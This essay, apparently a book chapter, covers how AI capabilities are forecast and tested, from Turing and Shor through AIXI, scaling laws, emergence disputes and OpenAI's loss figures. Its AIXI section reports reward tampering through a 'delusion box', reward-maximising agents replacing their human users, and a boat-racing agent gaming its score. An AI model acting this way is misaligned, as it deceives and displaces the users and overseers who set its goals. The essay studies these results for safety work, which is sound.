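The same paper also led to an upper bound on what machines can do, which textbooks now present as the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a program will eventually stop on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and runs H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs for ever, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and a program that is always right cannot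 exist.

Turing's argument applies to all possible programs, so he did not have to examine them one at a time. It also covers any extra software that a Turing machine could run. Few claims about what machines cannot do are this secure. But the theorem only rules out a general method for determining whether any given program stops. People can still prove that many particular programs stop, and the theorem does not settle whether GPT-3 can add.

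Universality guarantees that a computer can run any program somebody supplies, but it doesn't determine which programs people will find. Turing's 1936 work already implied that a universal machine could carry out the arithmetic inside a language model if somebody provided the weights, but it didn't imply that a model with those weights could translate French.

### Factoring with a quantum computer

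Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm describes how a quantum computer could do one particular task, finding the factors of a large number. Doing so would break much of the encryption in common use. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and its programs make wrong answers tend to cancel out, as waves can.

To factor a number N, choose a smaller number a that shares no factor with it except 1. Divide a, a², a³ and so on by N and note the remainders, which repeat after some number of steps r. For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so r = 4. Then raise a to the power r/2, which gives 7² = 49, and take the numbers on either side, 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, so 15 = 3 × 5. If r is odd, or the last step gives only 1 and N, start again with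 another a.

An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find r, for which nobody knows a fast method when N has hundreds of digits. Shor showed that a quantum computer could find r in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of digits. He had no such machine, and it was unclear whether one could work, because even slight disturbances cause errors in qubits. From 1995, Shor and others designed codes that spread one reliable qubit over many unreliable ones. Theorists then proved that such codes can make errors as rare as necessary if the hardware's error rate is below a certain threshold, which for the first time gave the prediction something like the margins that Drexler asks for.

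The hardware is still far behind the theory. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million imperfect qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number, a common size in encryption, in eight hours. In May 2025, Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than a million qubits working for less than a week, assuming about one error per thousand operations. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. In tests, its errors became rarer as the error-correcting code used more qubits, as the theory predicts. But demonstrations of Shor's algorithm have mostly factored tiny numbers such as 15 and 21, and no publicly known machine has come near the sizes used in encryption.

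Better designs cut the estimate by a factor of 20 between 2019 and 2025, although nobody had built the machine. They improved the lower bound on what the machine could do. There is no matching upper bound for ordinary computers, since nobody has proved that they can't also factor large numbers quickly.

### AIXI and the extension to AI

Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted similar foresight about AI. They point out that testing and formal verification apply only to a particular existing system. They proposed deriving the behaviour of whole classes of future agents from their mathematical structure, which they admit goes slightly beyond Drexler's definition. Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that tries to get as much reward as possible.

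At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could have produced everything it has seen so far, and gives more weight to shorter ones. It then works out what each program would return for every possible course of action, and takes the action with the highest weighted total reward, assuming it will also choose well at every later step.

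The formula has two parts. Let a_k be the action at step k, x_k the observation and reward that follow it, r_k the reward alone, and m the last step. The weight of a complete history is

w(x_1…x_m | a_1…a_m) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the sum runs over all programs q for which U(q, a_1…a_m) = x_1…x_m. Here U is a universal machine of Turing's kind and ℓ(q) is the length of the program in binary digits. The action at step k is then

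a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{x_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{x_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · w(x_1…x_m | a_1…a_m).

Each Σ adds up the possible responses of the world, and each "max" picks the best action at that point.

Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen, one 10 digits long and the other 13. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹³, so AIXI treats the shorter one as eight times as likely. If the shorter program implies that only the left lever gives a reward, and the longer one implies that only the right lever does, AIXI pulls the left lever. If the left lever gives no reward, the shorter program no longer fits, and AIXI switches to the right lever.

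No computer can follow this rule exactly. Muehlhauser and Hibbard say that the original AIXI is uncomputable "and therefore not a subject of exploratory engineering". They use variants that assume the environment contains only a finite amount of information, and say that the results they describe don't need infinite computation.

A finite computation can still be far too large to carry out. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible programs of 1,000 binary digits, more than any computer allowed by known physics could try. An approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games, but it samples only some of the possibilities, so it is a different agent. A finite variant that searches exhaustively would also fail Drexler's standard, unless its world was very small.

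### What the theorists derived

The work that Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe is mostly about what such agents would do with their rewards. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving agents a "delusion box" that lets them change their own inputs. An agent that maximises reward will use the box. If its task yields a reward of 0.8 per step, for example, the box can show it a reward of 1 at every step. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare this to experiments in the 1950s, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their brains and neglected to eat. Ring and Orseau also found that an agent that seeks knowledge does not choose to use the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself.

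In the same year, Daniel Dewey reached the related conclusion that AIXI-like agents will find and modify whatever part of the world produces their rewards. If human users give the rewards, such an agent will try to replace those users with a mechanism that gives rewards more reliably. As an alternative, he proposed "value learners", agents that start out uncertain about what their goals should be and learn this from evidence, though the designers have to specify what counts as evidence.

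Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that an agent can avoid the delusion box if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and, instead of a reward signal, a utility function that refers to its internal model of the world. Similarly, most people avoid addictive drugs because they foresee that addiction would change their motives in ways they now consider bad.

Orseau and Ring showed that if the environment can alter an agent's memory, then in some situations the simplest random agent can do better than the most intelligent deterministic one. For example, an environment could wipe the agent's memory after every step and reward only the action that the deterministic agent doesn't choose. The deterministic agent would make the same choice every time and never be rewarded, while an agent that flips a coin would be rewarded half the time.

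### From ideal agents to trained models

It is hard to predict the abilities of a particular trained model from these results. Tsiolkovsky, Turing and Shor could calculate an ability from a description of what produced it, and the AIXI theorists could calculate from the agent's rule for choosing actions. The developers of a language model have no such description, because its weights come from a search. Even if they train the model with rewards, the rewards only adjust the weights, and the finished network may or may not act to get more reward. Someone would have to study the network to find out whether Ring and Orseau's result applies to it.

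The results are also mostly about propensity. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can change its inputs and ask whether it will. Dewey's agent replaces its users if it has the means. Neither result shows whether a given model could do these things.

By definition, no agent can earn more reward than AIXI on average over all environments, weighted as AIXI weights them. This upper bound rules out hardly anything that anyone might build, because AIXI is uncomputable. The average also depends on the choice of U. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice can make AIXI assign such a high probability to losing all future reward if it departs from some fixed routine that it never explores.

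Lower bounds on what neural networks can do are easier to get, but a particular trained network may fall short of them. In 2023, Nayoung Lee and colleagues trained a network with about 10 million parameters to add three-digit numbers almost perfectly, which proves that a network of that size can do it. But the smaller versions of GPT-3 failed at nearly all such sums, though some had hundreds of times as many parameters. Some set of weights could have made them good at addition, but their training did not produce it.

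Muehlhauser and Hibbard's best reply is that researchers can use foresight about a class of systems to decide what to work on. They do not claim to predict what a particular model will score. They compare the AIXI results to a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson on the "confinement problem", the problem of stopping a program from leaking the data it handles. Lampson described the problem using theoretical models, and computer security researchers then worked on it. The study of value learners could be useful in the same way, even if nobody ever builds anything like AIXI.

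Shor's algorithm supports this reply. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published its first encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, though no such machine could yet break the old ones. Cryptographers needed to know only that such a machine was possible and what it would be able to do, not when it would arrive. The case for AI is weaker because future systems are less certain to belong to the classes the theorists analysed. Still, some trained systems do behave in related ways. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players by about 20 per cent on average without finishing the race.

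That is a good reason to study how reward can go wrong before building a more capable agent. But to predict how well the next model will write code, developers need a different method, and they usually start from the measured performance of earlier models.

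## Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Developers who want to forecast a model's performance before training it usually train some smaller models first. They use the same method at several budgets, fit a curve called a scaling law to the results, and extend it to the budget they plan to use. The curve doesn't explain how a network does arithmetic or writes code, so it is more like a chart for estimating a child's adult height than like Tsiolkovsky's rocket formula.

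The method works best for pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", then repeats this for every token in a text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. It is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, if the model gives every correct token a probability of 50 per cent, and 0 if it gives every correct token 100 per cent.

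A common form of the law is

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where L is the final loss and C is the computing power used in training. Developers find a, b and c by fitting the formula to the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows, and b determines how fast. The number a sets the size of that term. The last number, c, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because text is never completely predictable. If we subtract c from the loss and plot the result against C on logarithmic scales, the curve becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend.

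In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an early version of the law with no c and an exponent of about −0.05. With that exponent, ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, and 10,000 times as much multiplies it by 0.63. Reducing the loss takes large increases in computing power, but the improvement is regular enough to plan around.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

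OpenAI tested the method on GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the formula to models trained with at most a 10,000th of GPT-4's computing power, then predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the actual loss was very close.

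OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. A computer marks each answer by running it. This time the small models had used at most a 1,000th of GPT-4's computing power, and the formula was

−E_P[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k),

where E_P is the average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants. If a model solves one problem in half of its attempts and another in a quarter, the left side is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04. It falls towards zero as the model improves.

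The formula can't be used if a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore restricted it to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its forecasts before training finished, using only information from before training began. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate and most of the others were nearly as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

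The method successfully forecast an expected score, but only on part of a known test. The 15 problems OpenAI left out were the ones on which GPT-4 was most likely to do something that smaller models couldn't. The method also didn't predict performance on individual problems, because that sometimes got worse as models grew.

OpenAI also describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. The model has to decide whether somebody was right to take a bet. A bet with a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $10 has an expected value of −$89, so taking it was a mistake even if the person won. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes models' mistakes on the task to the solved examples in the prompt. Good bets win and bad bets lose in all of them, so a model can wrongly learn to judge a bet by its result.

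Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so anyone who had extended it would have wrongly expected GPT-4 to do worse still. OpenAI presents this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

### How a smooth loss can hide a jump

A score can rise suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10:

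| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 points to the score, while the much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 55. The table is only a rough guide, because the tokens are not independent and one wrong digit often leads to another.

A forecaster who knew the accuracy per token on sums could predict the jump. But developers usually track the average loss over a huge amount of text, very little of which is sums. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to the answer to a sum, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 0.1. The probability it assigns to the right digit rises from 14 to 90 per cent, but the average loss falls by only about 0.00002. Many abilities could therefore appear abruptly at different points in training while the average loss still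 fell smoothly.

### The dispute over emergence

In their 2022 paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of sudden improvements. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3's three-digit addition was one example.

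The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that this was because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right. Google's PaLM, which also reads from left to right but was trained with about eight times as much compute, later did better than guessing. A forecaster who had accepted the developers' explanation would have expected PaLM to fail too.

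Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps came mainly from how researchers marked the answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two measures. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's first choice among several options is correct.

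When they then marked GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right, the jumps became gradual improvements. Some of the apparent zeros also came from short tests. A model that gets one sum in 1,000 right has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums. Finally, they deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a measure with a sharp threshold.

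Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. The two groups therefore disagree less about what the models were doing than about whether anyone could have predicted it.

Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about why many of the curves look abrupt. But people often need the whole answer to be right, since a bank transfer with nine of ten account digits correct still goes to the wrong account. A forecaster therefore has to convert the smooth measure back into the chance of a completely correct answer, which only works if the smooth measure itself follows a predictable trend. Schaeffer and colleagues also chose which tasks to re-score after others had found the jumps, while a forecaster has to know beforehand which task to look at.

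Multiple-choice tests cause a further problem. Schaeffer and others' *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of scores to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 10 to 20 per cent, while the most probable wrong option goes from 15 to 25. The model still gets no credit, but it would have got full credit if the wrong option had stayed at 15. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as that of the correct one.

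*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small models can show about large ones, concludes that choosing measures carefully reduces this irregularity but does not eliminate it. For example, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that, even with smoother measures, models stayed near chance on some tests until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level. No one has yet explained why the threshold falls where it does.

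### How often benchmark trends hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether the famous jumps are rare exceptions, using 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. In only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, did the score closely follow a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. In the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

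Even the choice of text for measuring the loss affected the result. Some of the models were trained on a collection of web pages called C4, and others on a broader collection called RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner, although the CoQA scores hadn't changed.

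Lourie and colleagues then compared their results on ten of the tasks with those of a second research group, and the trends differed on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other. The groups had used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no trend was visible in the second group's results, apparently because the models' losses were too similar.

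The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of tasks and one family of experiments, so it doesn't apply to all abilities or to today's largest models. The researchers also say that better techniques might make these forecasts reliable. But given their result, a forecaster should first check that a particular test has a trend, instead of assuming one because the loss is predictable.

### Forecasting from scores near zero

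When every small model scores about zero, there is no trend to check. Researchers can let each model try a problem until it succeeds, but a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success needs 10,000 attempts on average. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can use less compute by helping the small models and measuring how much help they need.

The researchers tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The models came from Delphi, a series trained with the same recipe at 12 compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³. The Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs solved 0.5 to 2 per cent of the problems, while the largest solved 25.9 per cent.

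The method starts by making a series of easier versions of the benchmark. A number H, the hint level, says how much help the model gets, and H = 0 is the original test. The researchers tried three kinds of help:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, with the final answer removed. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30 per cent.
- Masking shows the whole solution but hides a random selection of its words. At H = 0.3, the model sees 30 per cent of them.
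- Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score. The method adds H times the teacher's scores to the model's own, so a larger H gives the teacher more influence.

The researchers then ran the small models at many hint levels. Accuracy rose smoothly with H, even for models that scored near zero without help. At a fixed hint level, it also rose smoothly with computing power. A single formula could therefore describe both effects:

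accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)σ(β₁s + β₂H + β₃)).

Here, s is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, and σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A and B are the highest and lowest levels of the curve, F is a floor for models that have not yet begun to improve, and the three β's are fitted numbers.

Because the formula adds β₁s and β₂H, help can substitute for computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 4. For a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs and tested at H = 1.5, the sum is 2 × 20 + 4 × 1.5 = 46. For a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs and tested without help, it is 2 × 23 = 46, so the formula predicts the same accuracy for both. The small model's performance with help therefore provides information about the large model's performance without it.

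To make the forecast, the researchers fitted the formula to the small models at all hint levels, then put in the large model's computing power and set H to 0. Their best Delphi result used logit mixing, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher and the full solution in the teacher's prompt. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest budget, they came within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9 per cent. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models without hints missed by 13 points, and by 12 even when the researchers added models of up to 10²² FLOPs.

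They also tested the method on four families of released models, using competition mathematics (AIME) and a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam. Across all the families and tests, including Delphi, hinting reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, a standard law fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score close to 100 per cent for the largest, which scored 12. The hinted forecast from the same two models, averaged over truncation and masking, was off by 3 points.

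These results are impressive, but the large models already existed, so they are not advance predictions like OpenAI's. The Delphi forecast also depended on training several copies of most of the small models from different random starting points. With one copy at each budget, the average error over nine forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. On Delphi, truncation and masking, which need no teacher, gave large errors in opposite directions in forecasts for budgets more than ten times the largest one fitted. Averaging the two hid much of this error.

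The main comparisons leave out cases in which every model in a family, including the largest, scored zero. They therefore provide little evidence of how often the formula gives a false alarm, predicting an ability that the larger model turns out to lack. A company would want to know this rate if it used the method to decide whether a planned model would be dangerous.

The method also needs an existing test. Truncation and masking require a correct worked solution to every problem, and logit mixing requires a teacher that is clearly better than the models it helps and divides text into the same tokens. Van Adrichem and colleagues acknowledge that tests with verified solutions will be harder to find as models improve, because the models will already do well on most of them. Hints could extend the method to longer tasks, for example by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model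 finish, but the researchers have not tried this.

### The abilities that appeared as OpenAI's loss fell

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that loss is the best single measure of progress because it stays useful when benchmarks become too easy. The figures come from the company's internal code. A loss of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens was e^(−0.99), or 37 per cent.

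| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

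The typical probability rose by only about ten percentage points between the model behind the first ChatGPT and one that could solve open problems in mathematics. That rise did not indicate which abilities would appear. Pachocki says it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would arrive at these levels. He expects further "transformative capabilities" as the probability rises from 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

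The data don't fully support this claim, even as a forecast of something unspecified. Pachocki has a handful of models, and they differ in much more than their loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that loss and mathematical ability may have improved together because everything was improving over time. The same post quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

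OpenAI's chart shows loss by date, so it is not a scaling law either. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training compute. Without such a plot, an outsider cannot separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automated research.

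### A limit based on loss

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not go beyond the first limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

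Setting a limit on loss makes sense if developers can forecast loss but not abilities. They would know roughly when a training run was going to cross the limit, and could prepare without knowing exactly which abilities would appear. A limit based on a list of dangerous abilities would miss any not on the list.

But loss only covers pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss. thezvi sees little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period seems to have come from training after pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much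 more capable after pretraining.

All the figures also come from a single set of code, which OpenAI chose because its researchers rely on it most. Pachocki concedes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they were trained on. Lourie and colleagues found that switching from web text to code can reverse a comparison, and this applies to modern models too, at least in principle. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that loss matches capability well when the pretraining data stay the same, but competing companies train on different data.

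Losses are also harder to compare when models divide text into tokens differently, because loss is averaged per token. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage of code add up to 90. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90. Another model that predicts the passage just as well overall, but divides it into 90 longer tokens, has a loss of 1.00. GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4, and some readers worry that the chart does not correct for this. If it doesn't, longer tokens could make the later models look worse than they are, which might explain part of the apparent standstill after GPT-4.

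Dividing the loss by the text's length in bytes, instead of the number of tokens, would remove this problem. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this after his company tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are comparable because both companies used the same test data and the same tokens, but Suleyman called access to OpenAI's data a special case.

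Finally, nobody knows c, the lowest possible loss. If it is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the loss that a better model could still remove. If it is 0.3, the same step removes about 13 per cent. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach c. The same reduction would then bring different gains at different points on the scale, which would make it harder to set a series of limits.

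### The record of human forecasters

Human forecasters can use information that a scaling law leaves out, such as how much money companies are likely to spend or which research ideas look promising. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions, to predict AI progress. In 2025, the institute compared their predictions with what had happened.

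Three questions concerned the best score by June 2025 on existing tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth asked when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to the actual outcomes:

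| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, though the experts were closer. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. One mistake about the general speed of progress could have caused all four misses, so they are not independent. Both groups also answered before ChatGPT came out and before developers began intensively training models to reason step by step.

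Answering these questions was harder than forecasting GPT-4 was for OpenAI, which knew how much computing power it would use and was training the model itself. The tournament's forecasters had to predict what any company would do within three years, including its budget, training methods and harness. Their one advantage was that someone else had already chosen what to forecast.

### Forecasting a score and naming an ability

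OpenAI's success with HumanEval, the hinted forecasts and the tournament's failures all concern tests chosen in advance. Given such a test, a forecaster can look for a trend in smaller models' scores and make a prediction that later results can prove wrong. Hinting makes this possible for some tests on which the small models score close to zero.

OpenAI's results in mathematics were harder to foresee, even though the company had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. An open problem has no reference solution to turn into a hint. Researchers could have made hints from recently solved problems of similar difficulty. That might have shown that models were close to solving open problems, although nobody knows how well the method works on research mathematics.

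Researchers can't predict an ability this way if nobody has thought of it, because they have no scores to extend. In 2019, a forecaster with enough small models could have predicted GPT-3's loss fairly well. But one of GPT-3's most useful abilities turned out to be picking up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and to predict that, the forecaster would first have had to think to test for it. Once someone has thought of an ability, researchers can write a benchmark for it, run the smaller models on it and see whether there is a trend. Pachocki's prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't specify a task, so researchers don't yet have a benchmark to run.

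## Whether testing a system is easier than making it

Once a model exists, developers can run it instead of forecasting what it will do, so testing looks like the easy part. The argument that testing a system is easier than making it has four premises:

- Checking an answer costs less than producing it.
- A claim about an ability reduces to a finite set of such checks.
- The checks represent the tasks that matter.
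- The tester needs no skill that the system lacks.

GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers is easy to test. There are 810,000 possible sums (900 × 900), a random thousand of them give a good estimate of the score, and anyone with a calculator can mark the answers. It is much less clear that a claim such as "this model can do research in mathematics" can be tested this way.

### Checking an answer and producing one

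To factor 8,051 by hand, a person might try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each prime after that. The 23rd attempt, 83, succeeds because 8,051 = 83 × 97. Checking the two factors takes only one multiplication. The gap between finding factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. Multiplying them digit by digit takes about a million small steps, which a computer finishes in a split second, but recovering them from their product is practically impossible.

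NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve.

The gap might also be smaller than experts assumed. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a standard NP problem called 3-SAT. The task is to choose "yes" or "no" for each of n variables so that every condition in a list holds, and the hypothesis says that the time any method needs grows exponentially with n. According to Inc. Russia, three specialists, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, will check the proof. Even if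 they confirm it, checking could still be far quicker than solving. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps would need about 1,000 steps for 100 variables instead of 10³⁰, but the number of steps would eventually outgrow any fixed power of n.

Jan Leike, who worked on AIXI before he led alignment research at OpenAI, argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields besides computing. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play that well, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept them.

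That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5 per cent, of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the accepted papers are correct. The reviewers clearly learn something in their 12 hours, but probably not enough to vouch for every result.

Leike himself gives exceptions. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. Checking code that may be malicious is also hard, because the reviewer can't safely run it, and writing a new program might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he limits the claim to "a lot of tasks that we care about".

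John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objects that the comparison with NP proves little. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the usual claim amounts to "checking is easier than solving when checking is easy". His counterexample is Turing's halting problem. No general method can check whether a program stops, but writing a program that stops is trivial.

A customer who wanted a program that stops could reply that this hardly matters, because the customer can reject any program that is too complicated to follow and ask for a simpler one. This works well for someone buying a program but less well for someone testing an AI system, because a tester who rejects every proof that is too hard to read will mark some correct proofs as failures and underestimate the system. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says he cares about the dispute because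 people could delegate almost any kind of work if checking were generally easy.

Leike's claim fits tasks in which a single good answer is easy to recognise, such as Sudoku, factoring or winning a game. Wentworth's objection fits claims that something holds in every case or that nobody has hidden anything, such as that a program is secure. Both can apply to the same product. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while anyone can quickly check whether it works. Very few people can check that it is secure, because one overlooked flaw may be enough for an attacker.

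### From single answers to an ability

Even when each answer is easy to check, a tester has to decide which answers to check and how many. Burden (2024) explains in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that people can combine a general system's tasks in arbitrary ways, for example by asking it to solve an equation through poetry in Latin. If tasks differ in ten respects, such as language, length and subject, and each has ten possible values, there are ten billion combinations. Burden concludes that nobody can test every combination.

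Testers can't cover every possible task, but they can estimate a system's average success well from a random sample. A sample of 1,000 tasks gives the average to within about 3 percentage points, however many tasks are possible, just as opinion pollsters don't need a larger sample for a larger country. Drawing that sample would require a list of the tasks that people will give a general system, and nobody has one. A small sample is also likely to miss rare failures. If a system fails dangerously on one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10 per cent chance of including one of those failures.

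Burden recommends measuring the underlying ability instead of the average score. If a system solves 80 per cent of the mazes in a test, the mazes may have been easy. It would be better to report the largest maze the system can reliably solve, since we could use that to predict how it will do on a new maze of a known size. But this only works if size is what makes mazes hard for the system. Burden asks what we should conclude about a chess program that beats the world champion and loses to an amateur. A test can also measure the wrong thing. A dog would get zero on a written intelligence test partly because it can't read, and a test designed for people may mismeasure a language model in a similar way.

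In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes a way to find out whether test results carry over to other situations. Evaluators see a model's results on one set of tests, then predict whether it will succeed at each task in a second set, without running it on them. A judge compares the predictions with the actual results. If the predictions are little better than chance, the first tests probably taught the evaluators little about how the model will behave after release.

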